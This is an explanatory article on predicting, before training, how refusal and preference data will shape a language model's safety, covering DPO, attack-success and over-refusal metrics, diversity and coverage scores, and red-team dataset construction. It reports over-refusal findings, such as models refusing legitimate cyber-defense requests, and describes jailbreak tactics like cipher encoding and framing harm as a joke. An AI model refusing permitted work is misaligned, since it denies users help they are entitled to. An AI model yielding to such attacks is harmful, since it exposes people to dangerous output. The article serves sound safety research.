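# Predicting how safety training data will generalize before training on it

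## What has to be predicted, and from what

Safety training data is the set of example conversations and comparisons that developers use to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave well. The model is first trained to predict text, mostly from the web. After this stage, which is the largest, it can continue a passage but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. It learns those habits from further training on a far smaller set of examples. These examples cannot include every request that people will send, so developers depend on generalization, which means that the model applies what it learned from the requests in the data to other requests. They usually find out how far the training generalized by testing the model afterward. Several research groups now try to predict this before training, while the data is still easy to change.

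### The training methods

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability that the model produces each successive word of those answers. Basic refusal training is SFT on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. A model that declines any request that would cause harm fits these examples, but a model that declines any request that mentions weapons may fit them too. The two rules give the same results on the training set but differ on other requests, which is much of why the effect of training is hard to predict.

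Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. Human raters did the marking in early work. Most popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model judging answers that other models wrote, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the difference between two answers matters more than which models wrote them. Some differences between chosen and rejected answers are accidental. Lambert notes that judge models such as GPT-4 tend to favor longer answers and answers that resemble their own.

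Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on these pairs without a separate scoring model. For a prompt x with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen answer, and π₀(c|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy from before the run. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It can therefore fall while both become less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls further, and Lambert reports that this often happens. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Nobody understands the practical effect well, but it makes forecasting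 harder, because the dataset shows which answers should become less likely but not which ones will replace them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a scorer rates them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a program, such as a unit test, or a reward model, which developers train on preference data to imitate a human judge. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that training against a reward model teaches taste, while training against a program teaches judgment. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the model gives several answers to each question, and each answer's credit depends on how its score compares with the others in the group.

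A developer using SFT or DPO on a fixed dataset has all the training text before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its answers during training, so the developer starts with only the prompts and the scorer. This leaves less data to base a forecast on, and Lambert observes that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into frontier models.

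### Attack success and over-refusal

A forecast has to cover both attack success and over-refusal. The attack success rate, the usual measure of failure, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Over-refusal is refusing harmless requests, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones. A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out. A forecaster who predicted only attack success could therefore approve a dataset that trains a model to refuse everything.

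In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that did nearly this. They sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then with look-alike characters replacing the usual letters, below a note announcing the encoding. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Under the encoding, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but only 30% of the encoded harmless ones. The difference between the refusal rates for encoded harmful and harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, was 0.00 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. A test with only harmful requests would have wrongly ranked Llama above Qwen. The figures depend on the encoding, and under another one Llama kept a gap of 0.18.

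Over-refusal also causes problems outside the laboratory. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition and found that the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Training that taught the models a rule about vocabulary would probably produce this pattern.

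Attack success rates also mean little unless we know how they were measured, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, an attacker who makes 392 tries, the number used in a published attack, has a 98% chance of at least one success. The measured rate also depends on the judge that labels answers as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, two models each fail on exactly half of the requests. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each model gives rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts failures for the first and undercounts them for the second. A forecast of attack success can be checked only if it specifies the requests, the number of tries and the judge.

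### The forecasting problem

Let M be a model, D a dataset, F a behavior that a judge can recognize in an answer, and T a body of requests, or traffic. Write F(M, T) for the rate of F when M answers requests from T, and M_D for the model that results from training M on D with a stated recipe. The task is to estimate

Δ = F(M_D, T) − F(M, T)

without producing M_D. Refusal data calls for two such estimates: the change in harmful answers to harmful requests, which ought to be negative, and the change in refusals of harmless ones, which ought to be near zero.

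Published versions of the task differ in what the forecaster must predict. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict the rate of the behavior after training. *Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, where the forecaster gives the probability that training raises a given failure by more than harmless data would in the same model. The comparison with harmless data is sensible because any fine-tuning changes a model's behavior a little. Both groups study bad behavior that training adds, whereas safety training is meant to reduce it, but the question has the same form.

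The easiest forecasts to make use only the data. A forecaster can count topics, measure how much the examples vary, or have a person or another model read them. These forecasts are limited because they are the same for every model. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes across their training runs, the model for 19%, and the type of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular pairings of model and dataset, along with noise in the labels. Inspecting the data can also miss an effect entirely. Wang and colleagues trained models on harmless-looking text that shifted the models' stated favorites toward pandas or Ronald Reagan, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data found anything.

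A forecaster who also has M before it is trained on D can run the data through it and record its internal activity, or ask it the test questions. Wang and colleagues take the first approach, using about a fifth as much compute as the training run. Outsiders cannot record the internal activity of most commercial models because the internals are private.

Forecasting becomes closer to ordinary statistics when results are available from earlier runs on other models or datasets. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model, combining descriptors of each dataset with measurements from a short trial run. It predicted performance rather than safety, and a trial run is, strictly, a small amount of training. Chen and colleagues gave language model forecasters a table of results from weaker models trained on the same data. The forecasters' AUROC, a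 ranking score on which guessing earns 0.5, rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Earlier runs cost money, however, and none exist for a truly new dataset.

### Which requests count

A request is in-distribution if the training data contains similar requests, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The distinction is a matter of degree, and people who disagree about whether safety training "generalized" are often thinking of different kinds of requests.

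Held-out examples are examples from D that a developer sets aside before training. They have the same authors, templates and topics as the rest of D, so a good result on them shows that the model learned D but is weak evidence about how it will handle requests from other sources.

The test sets that developers curate are a poor substitute for ordinary traffic, meaning what users actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It examined misbehaviors whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Prompts that had elicited misbehavior from earlier models predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers instead took a uniform sample of past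 conversations and had the new model write the next answer, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time on comparable categories. This procedure needs the finished model, so it can't forecast from training data alone, but it suggests that T should be a uniform sample of real conversations. Changes in the traffic over time also reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. Without the errors caused by their imperfect copy of the production environment, the largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

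Hostile traffic has no fixed sample, because attackers watch how M_D responds and rewrite their requests until one works. T therefore depends on the model whose behavior is being predicted. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which are developed on the target model, from transfer attacks, which are developed on another model. A forecaster can write down a set of transfer attacks in advance. For direct attacks, the best a forecaster can do is fix the attacker's method and budget and predict the outcome of the search. Encoded requests often succeed through mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not.

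Forecasters that learn from past runs must also generalize, because they will be used on new models and new data. Chen and colleagues test both together by training forecasters on 12 weaker models, then testing them on five stronger ones with datasets that were absent from the forecasters' training.

### Scoring a forecast

Some forecasts are quantities, such as an attack success rate after training. Rank correlation measures whether the forecaster put the cases in the right order. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation, and −1 for an exactly reversed order. R-squared measures how close the forecasts are to the outcomes. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their average. A perfect forecast scores 1, always predicting the average outcome scores 0, and worse forecasts score below 0.

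The two can come apart badly. Wang and colleagues predicted how training on each of four datasets would change the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named a particular favorite. Subtracting the rate before training gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Favorite | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| Panda | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| United Kingdom | +7.6 | +5.8 |
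| New York City | +7.2 | −72.4 |

The predictions rank the four cases correctly, so the rank correlation is 1, but R-squared is 0.07. The forecast for Reagan was too small by a factor of seven, and the one for New York had the wrong sign. Four cases with such narrow gaps between predictions cannot establish much about the method, but they show that a good rank correlation can make it look more accurate than it is. The order may be all a developer needs to choose the safer of two datasets, but deciding whether a model will be fit to release requires predicting the size of the effect.

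For rare behaviors, the ratio of the measured rate to the predicted rate is more informative than the difference between them. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for one misbehavior in GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. The difference is only about 0.03 percentage points, but the measured rate is about 21 times the predicted rate.

Other forecasts are probabilities of a yes-or-no event, such as a training run going wrong. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly picked case that went wrong had a higher forecast than a randomly picked case that did not. AUROC depends heavily on which cases are pooled. Chen and colleagues tried a forecaster that was given no information about the dataset and used only how often each type of failure usually occurs. It scored 0.713 over all cases but exactly 0.5 among cases of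 the same failure type. It gave all cases of a type the same forecast, so it was useless for choosing between datasets.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose 22% of runs go wrong, which is close to the rate in the test by Chen and colleagues (95 of 426 cases), and a forecaster answers 22% every time. Each run that goes wrong scores (0.22 − 1)² = 0.6084, and each of the others scores 0.22² = 0.0484. The average is 0.22 × 0.6084 + 0.78 × 0.0484 = 0.172. A useful forecaster must score lower than that, so it isn't enough to beat the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The best forecaster in the test scored 0.134.

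A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score is sensitive to calibration, but AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. When Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the four inputs that their best forecaster used, its AUROC was 0.785, close to that forecaster's 0.801. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than if it had answered 22% every time.

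## Measuring how varied a training set is

If the harmful requests in a refusal dataset all concern weapons, a model can fit the data by refusing any mention of weapons. Adding requests about poisons, fraud and stalking prevents this, and each further kind of harm rules out other narrow rules. A varied dataset should therefore generalize better than a uniform one of the same size, and a developer can measure its variety before training.

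There is no agreed way to measure how varied a training set is. The software tool *emb-diversity* (2026) implements about 20 measures, all based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Other measures use the words themselves or the changes that training on each example would make to a model. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same pair of datasets in opposite orders.

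### Words and average distances

The oldest measures count words. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a standard one that divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. A related measure is 2-gram entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each distinct word pair's share of all word pairs in the dataset. It is zero if one pair repeats throughout and highest when all the pairs are equally common.

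Word counts ignore meaning, which is a serious problem for safety data. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share four of their five word pairs, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Two paraphrases of the same harmful request may share no word pairs.

Embeddings capture more of the meaning. The usual way to turn them into a single number is to average 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

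The average dissimilarity between prompts levels off quickly as a dataset grows more varied. Suppose a dataset has m equally large groups of prompts. Prompts in the same group are identical, and prompts in different groups are wholly dissimilar. Two prompts picked at random come from different groups with probability 1 − 1/m, so the average dissimilarity is also 1 − 1/m. It is 0.5 for two groups and 0.95 for 20, but going from 20 groups to 40 adds only 0.025.

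Copying conversations also barely changes the average cosine distance. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built sets of 10,000 conversations by copying 100 unique ones 100 times each. The average distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 conversations drawn at random from the full pool, because about 99% of the pairs still consisted of two different conversations. Models trained on the copies performed far worse.

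A similar problem occurs with hostile prompts. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several ways of generating attacks automatically. One method's attacks scored as highly diverse but looked fairly uniform to people.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to behave like a count. The idea comes from ecology, where a common measure of diversity is the effective number of species in a population. To calculate the score for n examples, a developer first chooses a similarity function k that gives 1 for identical examples, such as the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The similarities of all pairs form an n × n matrix K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

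Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. For this to hold, the function k must be positive semidefinite, as cosine similarity is. The sum in the formula is the entropy of those shares. The score ranges from 1, when all the examples are identical, to n, when no two are at all similar.

A set of four prompts might consist of two pairs, with identical prompts within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs. The matrix K/4 then has eigenvalues 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The entropy is log 2, with 0 log 0 counted as 0, so the score is 2, the number of different prompts. Four such groups of equal size would score 4 and eight would score 8, whereas average dissimilarity levels off as groups are added.

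For 100 identical prompts and one wholly different prompt, the nonzero eigenvalues are 100/101 and 1/101, and the entropy is about 0.056, so the score is about 1.06. Without the odd prompt, it would be exactly 1. If the 100 prompts ask for bomb instructions in plain English and the odd one asks in a cipher, the odd one may be the most valuable example in the dataset, but it hardly changes the score. Including it ten times instead of once would raise the score to about 1.36 without adding a new kind of request.

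Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, address this weakness with a family of scores,

Vendi score of order q = exp( (1/(1 − q)) · log Σ λᵢ^q )

where the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. As q approaches 1, this becomes the original score. Smaller values of q give rare items more weight. For the 101 prompts, the score is about 1.2 at q = 0.5 and 1.7 at q = 0.1, and it would be 2 at q = 0. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generative models' output. The drawback is that low orders also tend to rise with small differences inside a group. In real text, where no two prompts have a similarity of exactly 0 or 1, a low-order score may rise because of a new kind of attack or because of many slight rewordings of an old one.

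The Vendi score also depends on dataset size. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the score rises with the number of examples drawn, even if they all come from the same source. A developer should therefore compare datasets only at equal size.

### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues built NovelSum to deal with copies and with uneven crowding. Each example x gets a novelty value,

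v(x) = Σⱼ (1/rⱼ) · √sⱼ · d(x, xⱼ)

and the dataset's score is the sum of these values. Here d is the cosine distance between two embeddings, and rⱼ is the rank of xⱼ among the neighbors of x, with 1 for the nearest. The nearest neighbor counts in full and the hundredth counts for a hundredth, so an example with many copies gets little novelty from them and only a small amount from everything farther away. The factor sⱼ is larger where the pool of available data is crowded around xⱼ. Yang and colleagues included it because in fields such as mathematics and code, texts with similar embeddings can still contain different information.

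The researchers tested NovelSum by training LLaMA-3-8B on each of 53 datasets of 10,000 conversations, mostly drawn from one large pool. GPT-4 judged the resulting models on two benchmarks of general instruction following. For each diversity measure, the researchers averaged two correlations with performance, the rank correlation and Pearson's, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. NovelSum averaged 0.97. The best of 11 other measures averaged 0.86, the Vendi score (at order 0.5) 0.78 and average cosine distance 0.76. The share of distinct words in each text averaged −0.27. With Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets, NovelSum averaged 0.90 and no other measure exceeded 0.76.

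The figure of 0.97 somewhat overstates how useful NovelSum is, because 24 of the 53 datasets consisted of copies, including three that repeated a single conversation 10,000 times. Such datasets are easy to recognize as poor training data without a formula. NovelSum still predicts performance well without them. When results are averaged over repeated runs, the nine selection methods that don't deliberately copy data rank in almost the same order by NovelSum as by performance, with one adjacent pair swapped.

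A bigger worry is that the correlation depends heavily on the settings. Using sⱼ in place of its square root lowers it from 0.97 to 0.76, and removing the weights for nearness lowers it to 0.55. The best settings for conversations with a general assistant may be wrong for refusals, and a developer would need training runs to find out. Yang and colleagues also dropped every text shorter than 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) because short samples were often poor and lay far from the rest. This filter would remove most basic refusal data, where a one-line request gets a one-line answer.

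### G-Vendi

Embeddings describe what a text is about, which may differ from what a model learns from it. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han et al., 2025) measures the learning more directly, using gradients. An example's loss gradient is a list with one number per model parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

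Suppose a model takes one small training step of size η on example z. Its loss on another example z′ then falls by approximately

η · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the loss gradient and the second dot stands for the dot product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, training on z helps with z′. If they are at right angles, it makes almost no difference, and if they point in opposite directions it does damage. A developer who knows which z′ matters can look for training examples with a similar gradient, and the same calculation can help to find harmful examples. When the future requests are unknown, Jung and colleagues reason, the best policy is to have gradients in many directions, so that any new request is likely to be close to some of them. *Spokes* (2026), which applies the measure to the choice of pretraining data, adds that gradients at right angles make for less redundant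 updates that interfere less with one another.

G-Vendi takes four steps:

1. Feed each example, a prompt x with an answer y, to a small proxy model and compute the gradient of −log P(y|x). Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as it was, without training it further.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Multiply the result by a random matrix of 1s and −1s, which compresses about half a billion numbers to 1,024. Apart from a change of scale, this very probably leaves the dot products between examples almost unchanged.
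4. Calculate the Vendi score, using the dot products of the compressed gradients as similarities.

A low score means a few directions account for most of the gradients, so the examples mostly teach the same thing. The developer can compute the score without the model that will eventually be trained or any examples of deployment traffic.

Jung and colleagues tested this measure on an unusually large scale. They had one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write 1.5 million math problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then drew 300 subsets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples from these pools. Random subsets would all have been about equally diverse, so they made some more varied by sampling evenly across clusters, made others less varied by repeatedly adding near neighbors,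 and mixed subsets to fill the range. Quality stayed roughly constant because the same model wrote every example in the same way. They trained a model on each subset and compared its accuracy on seven benchmarks from other sources with that of a model trained on the whole pool.

| Measure | Mathematics: rank correlation | Mathematics: R-squared | Language inference: rank correlation | Language inference: R-squared |
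|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.823 | 0.893 | 0.791 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.659 | 0.841 | 0.622 |
| Average embedding dissimilarity | 0.751 | 0.583 | 0.806 | 0.582 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.736 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.497 |

The embeddings came from a model 14 times larger than the proxy, so G-Vendi's advantage did not come from a bigger model. The proxy also doesn't need to resemble the model being trained. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the proxy, the rank correlation on mathematics was 0.909 for subsets of 10,000 examples, though it fell to 0.772 with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B without instruction training.

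A varied set of 10,000 examples often beat a less varied set of 100,000 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. On test problems from the same sources as the seed examples, however, size mattered more and variety mattered less. Testing on held-out examples would therefore understate how much a varied dataset helps with unfamiliar requests, which safety training has to handle.

These R-squared values describe how well a trend line fitted existing results. For each measure, the researchers reported the better fit of two line shapes. A developer with a single new dataset has no such line, and would need earlier runs on similar data to convert a G-Vendi score of 60 into a rate of harmful answers. Without those runs, the score can only rank datasets.

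One experiment shows why gradients and embeddings can disagree. Jung and colleagues generated two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems by prompting a model with seed problems and a persona, such as a particular kind of worker. *DiverseReason* used 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas. *DiversePersona* used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so its stories varied widely but its reasoning did not. On samples of 10,000, the results were:

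| Dataset | Performance on unseen benchmarks | G-Vendi | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The worse dataset got the better embedding score. Safety data could have the same defect if a developer took 100 harmful requests and had a model rewrite each one in the voices of 100 different people.

The evidence so far is correlational, but the researchers also used gradients to create data. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, clusters the existing examples by gradient, has a language model write new ones, and keeps only those that fall in sparse clusters. A language inference model trained on 515,000 such examples averaged 74.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for the same model trained on the best earlier mixture, which had 943,000 examples. In mathematics, performance kept improving up to a million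 Prismatic Synthesis examples, whereas data generated with plain prompting or personas stopped helping at around 50,000 to 100,000.

Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets that come from completely different processes, because the strong correlation appeared only when they held quality constant. This severely limits the measure's use in practice. A developer choosing between refusals written by contractors and refusals written by a model doesn't know which dataset is of higher quality, so a higher G-Vendi score for one is little help in deciding between them.

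Forecasts that add up the scores of single examples are also less reliable for varied datasets. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) formed groups of synthetic examples whose average individual value to a model was almost identical, and found that the effect of training on a whole group varied much more widely. They proved that the gap between a group's effect and its average individual value is at most a constant times the spread of the gradients within the group. In their experiments, that spread had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the gap, compared with at most 0.48 for the Vendi score.

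### What is known about safety data

The main tests of NovelSum and G-Vendi cover general instruction following, mathematics and language inference, where a better model is simply one that gives better answers. A diversity score does not separate attack success from over-refusal, so a dataset with a thousand kinds of harmful request and no harmless ones could score very well.

No one seems to have published an experiment that calculates NovelSum or G-Vendi for a set of refusals and then tests how the trained model handles unfamiliar harmful requests. The closest test is in *Less is Enough*, where Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify requests as toxic or safe. The training set combined ordinary requests, hostile prompts from red-teamers (people who try to provoke bad behavior) and synthetic additions. They tested the model on 2,853 real user queries, about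 7% of them toxic, and measured performance as the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 7%.

Several standard measures of variety predicted performance poorly. Across synthetic datasets, performance had a correlation of about 0.57 with 2-gram entropy, about −0.58 with the share of distinct words, and weak, inconsistent correlations with measures of how widely the embeddings spread. The researchers' own measure reached about 0.93. It is the share of toxicity-related features in a language model's internal activity that at least one synthetic example activates. It measures coverage, because it compares the dataset with a list of what should be there.

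Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to pursue variety for its own sake. They bound a trained model's error by the sum of two terms. One grows with the distance between the training data and the target task, and the other has an upper limit that rises with the dataset's entropy. In this analysis, more variety helps only if it brings the data closer to the target task. An upper bound does not determine the actual error, but the argument fits their results on toxic requests.

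They also tested Prismatic Synthesis on this task, where 200 synthetic examples raised performance from 39.0% to 52.1%. Three simpler methods reached between 49.5% and 50.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs, while the method based on missing features reached 62.6%. Gradient-based variety therefore did not show the large advantage it had in mathematics, although 200 examples is a very small set for a method designed to work at the scale of a million. Recognizing toxic requests is also only part of refusing them, since a model can recognize one and still answer it.

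G-Vendi may also have difficulty with refusals, because its gradient comes from the loss on the answer, and in basic refusal data the answers are much alike while the requests differ. The score could therefore depend heavily on how much the wording of the refusals varies. Varied wording may be useful in itself, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that more varied opening words made refusal harder to remove from a small model's internals. But this variety would be a poor predictor of whether the model recognizes a new kind of harmful request.

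*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) varied a model's internal activity instead of the training text, disturbing it in many different ways while training the model to refuse. Training without the disturbances fitted the refusal data fastest and gave the lowest training loss, but it left the model much easier to jailbreak. Training with only the 64 most dissimilar disturbances protected the model about as well as training with the full set. This supports the idea that the variety of training conditions matters more than their number, but it doesn't provide a way to score a dataset of requests and refusals before training.

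## Measuring coverage, and what red-team datasets cover

A coverage score compares the examples in a dataset with the requests that the model ought to handle, whereas a diversity score compares the examples only with one another. A developer therefore needs information from outside the dataset to calculate coverage. Grid coverage requires a list of the kinds of request that matter, and radius coverage requires a sample of actual requests.

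### Grid coverage

The developer chooses dimensions, such as request topic, attack style and language, and lists the possible values of each. Every combination of values is a cell. A person or a model assigns each training example to a cell. Grid coverage is the share of cells that contain enough examples.

A coverage figure reflects only gaps along the dimensions the developer listed. Suppose a refusal dataset has ten topics and eight attack styles, and all 80 combinations occur, so coverage is 100%. If the developer adds language as a third dimension, with five values, there are 400 combinations. If all the data is in English, only 80 of them occur, and coverage is 20%. Separating single messages from longer conversations could halve that to 10%. A developer who never thought of language would still report 100% for the same dataset.

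Counting each dimension separately also hides gaps. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a tool that generates attacks on AI agents. The tool's first 500 successful attacks covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies, but not all 108 combinations of the two. They covered just over 95 combinations (about 88%) in one setting and just over 65 (about 60%) in another.

The developer must also decide how many examples fill a cell. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use the formula

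coverage = (1 / PL) · Σₚ Σₗ [xₚₗ > N]

where P is the number of safety policies, L is the number of languages, and xₚₗ is the count for policy p in language l. The bracket equals 1 if the count exceeds the threshold N and 0 if it does not. They score automated attackers, so they count successful attacks, but a developer could count training examples instead. Their grid has the 14 policies of Llama Guard, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe), and eight languages. The attacker gets 10,000 attempts per cell and N is 1,000, so a cell counts only if more than 10% of attempts succeed. Prompts that share too many word pairs with an earlier success don't count.

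The threshold N can affect coverage as much as the grid does. If 40 of the 80 cells in the example hold 190 examples each and the other 40 hold 10 each, coverage is 100% when N is 0 and 50% when N is 100. There is no general rule for how many examples a model needs in a cell.

Coverage scores can also mislead when the same list guides both the writing and the counting. A developer who asks a model for one request per cell and then counts the instructions will always measure 100% coverage. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an attacker that builds its attacks from a taxonomy of techniques, and it warns that a high coverage score on that taxonomy could reflect how the attacks were made. It therefore labels every successful attack afterward from the text alone, because a model asked to use one technique may use another.

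### Radius coverage

Radius coverage replaces the list of categories with distances between embeddings. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) developed it for choosing which images to label. For safety data, a target request is covered if at least one training example lies within a distance δ of it, and coverage is the share of target requests that are covered. The developer needs an embedding model, a radius and a sample of target requests, ideally from deployment traffic, which differs measurably from most benchmarks. Radius coverage gives common requests more weight than rare ones, whereas a grid weights every cell equally.

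If the distances from five target requests to their nearest training examples are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, coverage is 40% at a radius of 0.25, 80% at 0.6 and 100% at 1. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) points out that a single ball covers everything if its radius is large enough. A developer therefore needs to know the radius to interpret a coverage figure.

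Yehuda and colleagues choose the radius by considering what it lumps together. They define purity as the share of requests for which every possible request within δ has the same correct label. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, they prove that

error rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

In the proof, every uncovered request counts as an error. A covered request can be misclassified only if its nearest training example, which lies within δ, has a different label, and then the request's surroundings are not pure. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. The error rate is at most 35% with 70% coverage and 95% purity, but that limit rises to 55% with 95% coverage and 50% purity. Yehuda and colleagues take the largest radius that keeps purity at about 95%. Because the labels are unknown, they estimate purity from clusters of similar examples.

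A language model does not copy its nearest training example, so the bound doesn't apply. Purity still matters for safety data, because many harmful requests have harmless neighbors. Asking how to kill a person, for example, resembles asking how to kill a computer process. An example that teaches a model to refuse the harmful request should not count as covering the harmless one. A developer can avoid this mistake by measuring coverage separately for harmful and harmless requests.

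Radius coverage can reveal types of requests that the training data misses and nobody thought to list, but only if the target sample includes those requests and the embedding places them far from the training data. Some embedding models are designed to place translations close together. With such an embedding, English training data would seem to cover the same requests in Korean, even if the trained model doesn't refuse them in Korean.

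### How red-team datasets are made

Most harmful requests in safety data come from red-teaming, and a dataset's coverage depends heavily on who or what wrote the attacks.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States, whom Anthropic paid to hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the attacks also produced preference data. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white and none was under 25. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for insults starting with a given letter.

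Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 of these attacks using a list of 20 topics. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying were the most common, while self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were rarer. Reviewers also often used the tag "Other", a sign that the list was incomplete. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. The dataset also lacked attacks that asked the model to play a malevolent character, a type that Anthropic's staff had found themselves.

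*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from chats by users who had not been asked to attack a model. The researchers started with single-turn chats that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model. They identified 35 tactics by hand, and GPT-4 then searched the prompts for these and for new ones. Grouping the results gave about 5,700 distinct tactics, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as a joke. The prompts used about six tactics each on average, compared with fewer than two in a sample from Anthropic's dataset.

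The researchers used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has four parts:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote in 13 risk categories
- 50,050 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- 82,728 jailbreaks, which GPT-4 and Mixtral made by rewriting the direct harmful requests with two to seven tactics each
- 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

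The way the researchers collected the tactics limits which attacks the set contains. Single-turn chats exclude attacks that develop over a conversation. Prompts also had to succeed against a small model, which can't read many of the ciphers that a stronger model can, so this requirement probably removed some of the attacks that exploit mismatched generalization. The researchers note that their two sources may not include every tactic that people use, and that prompts written by models do not fully resemble those of real users.

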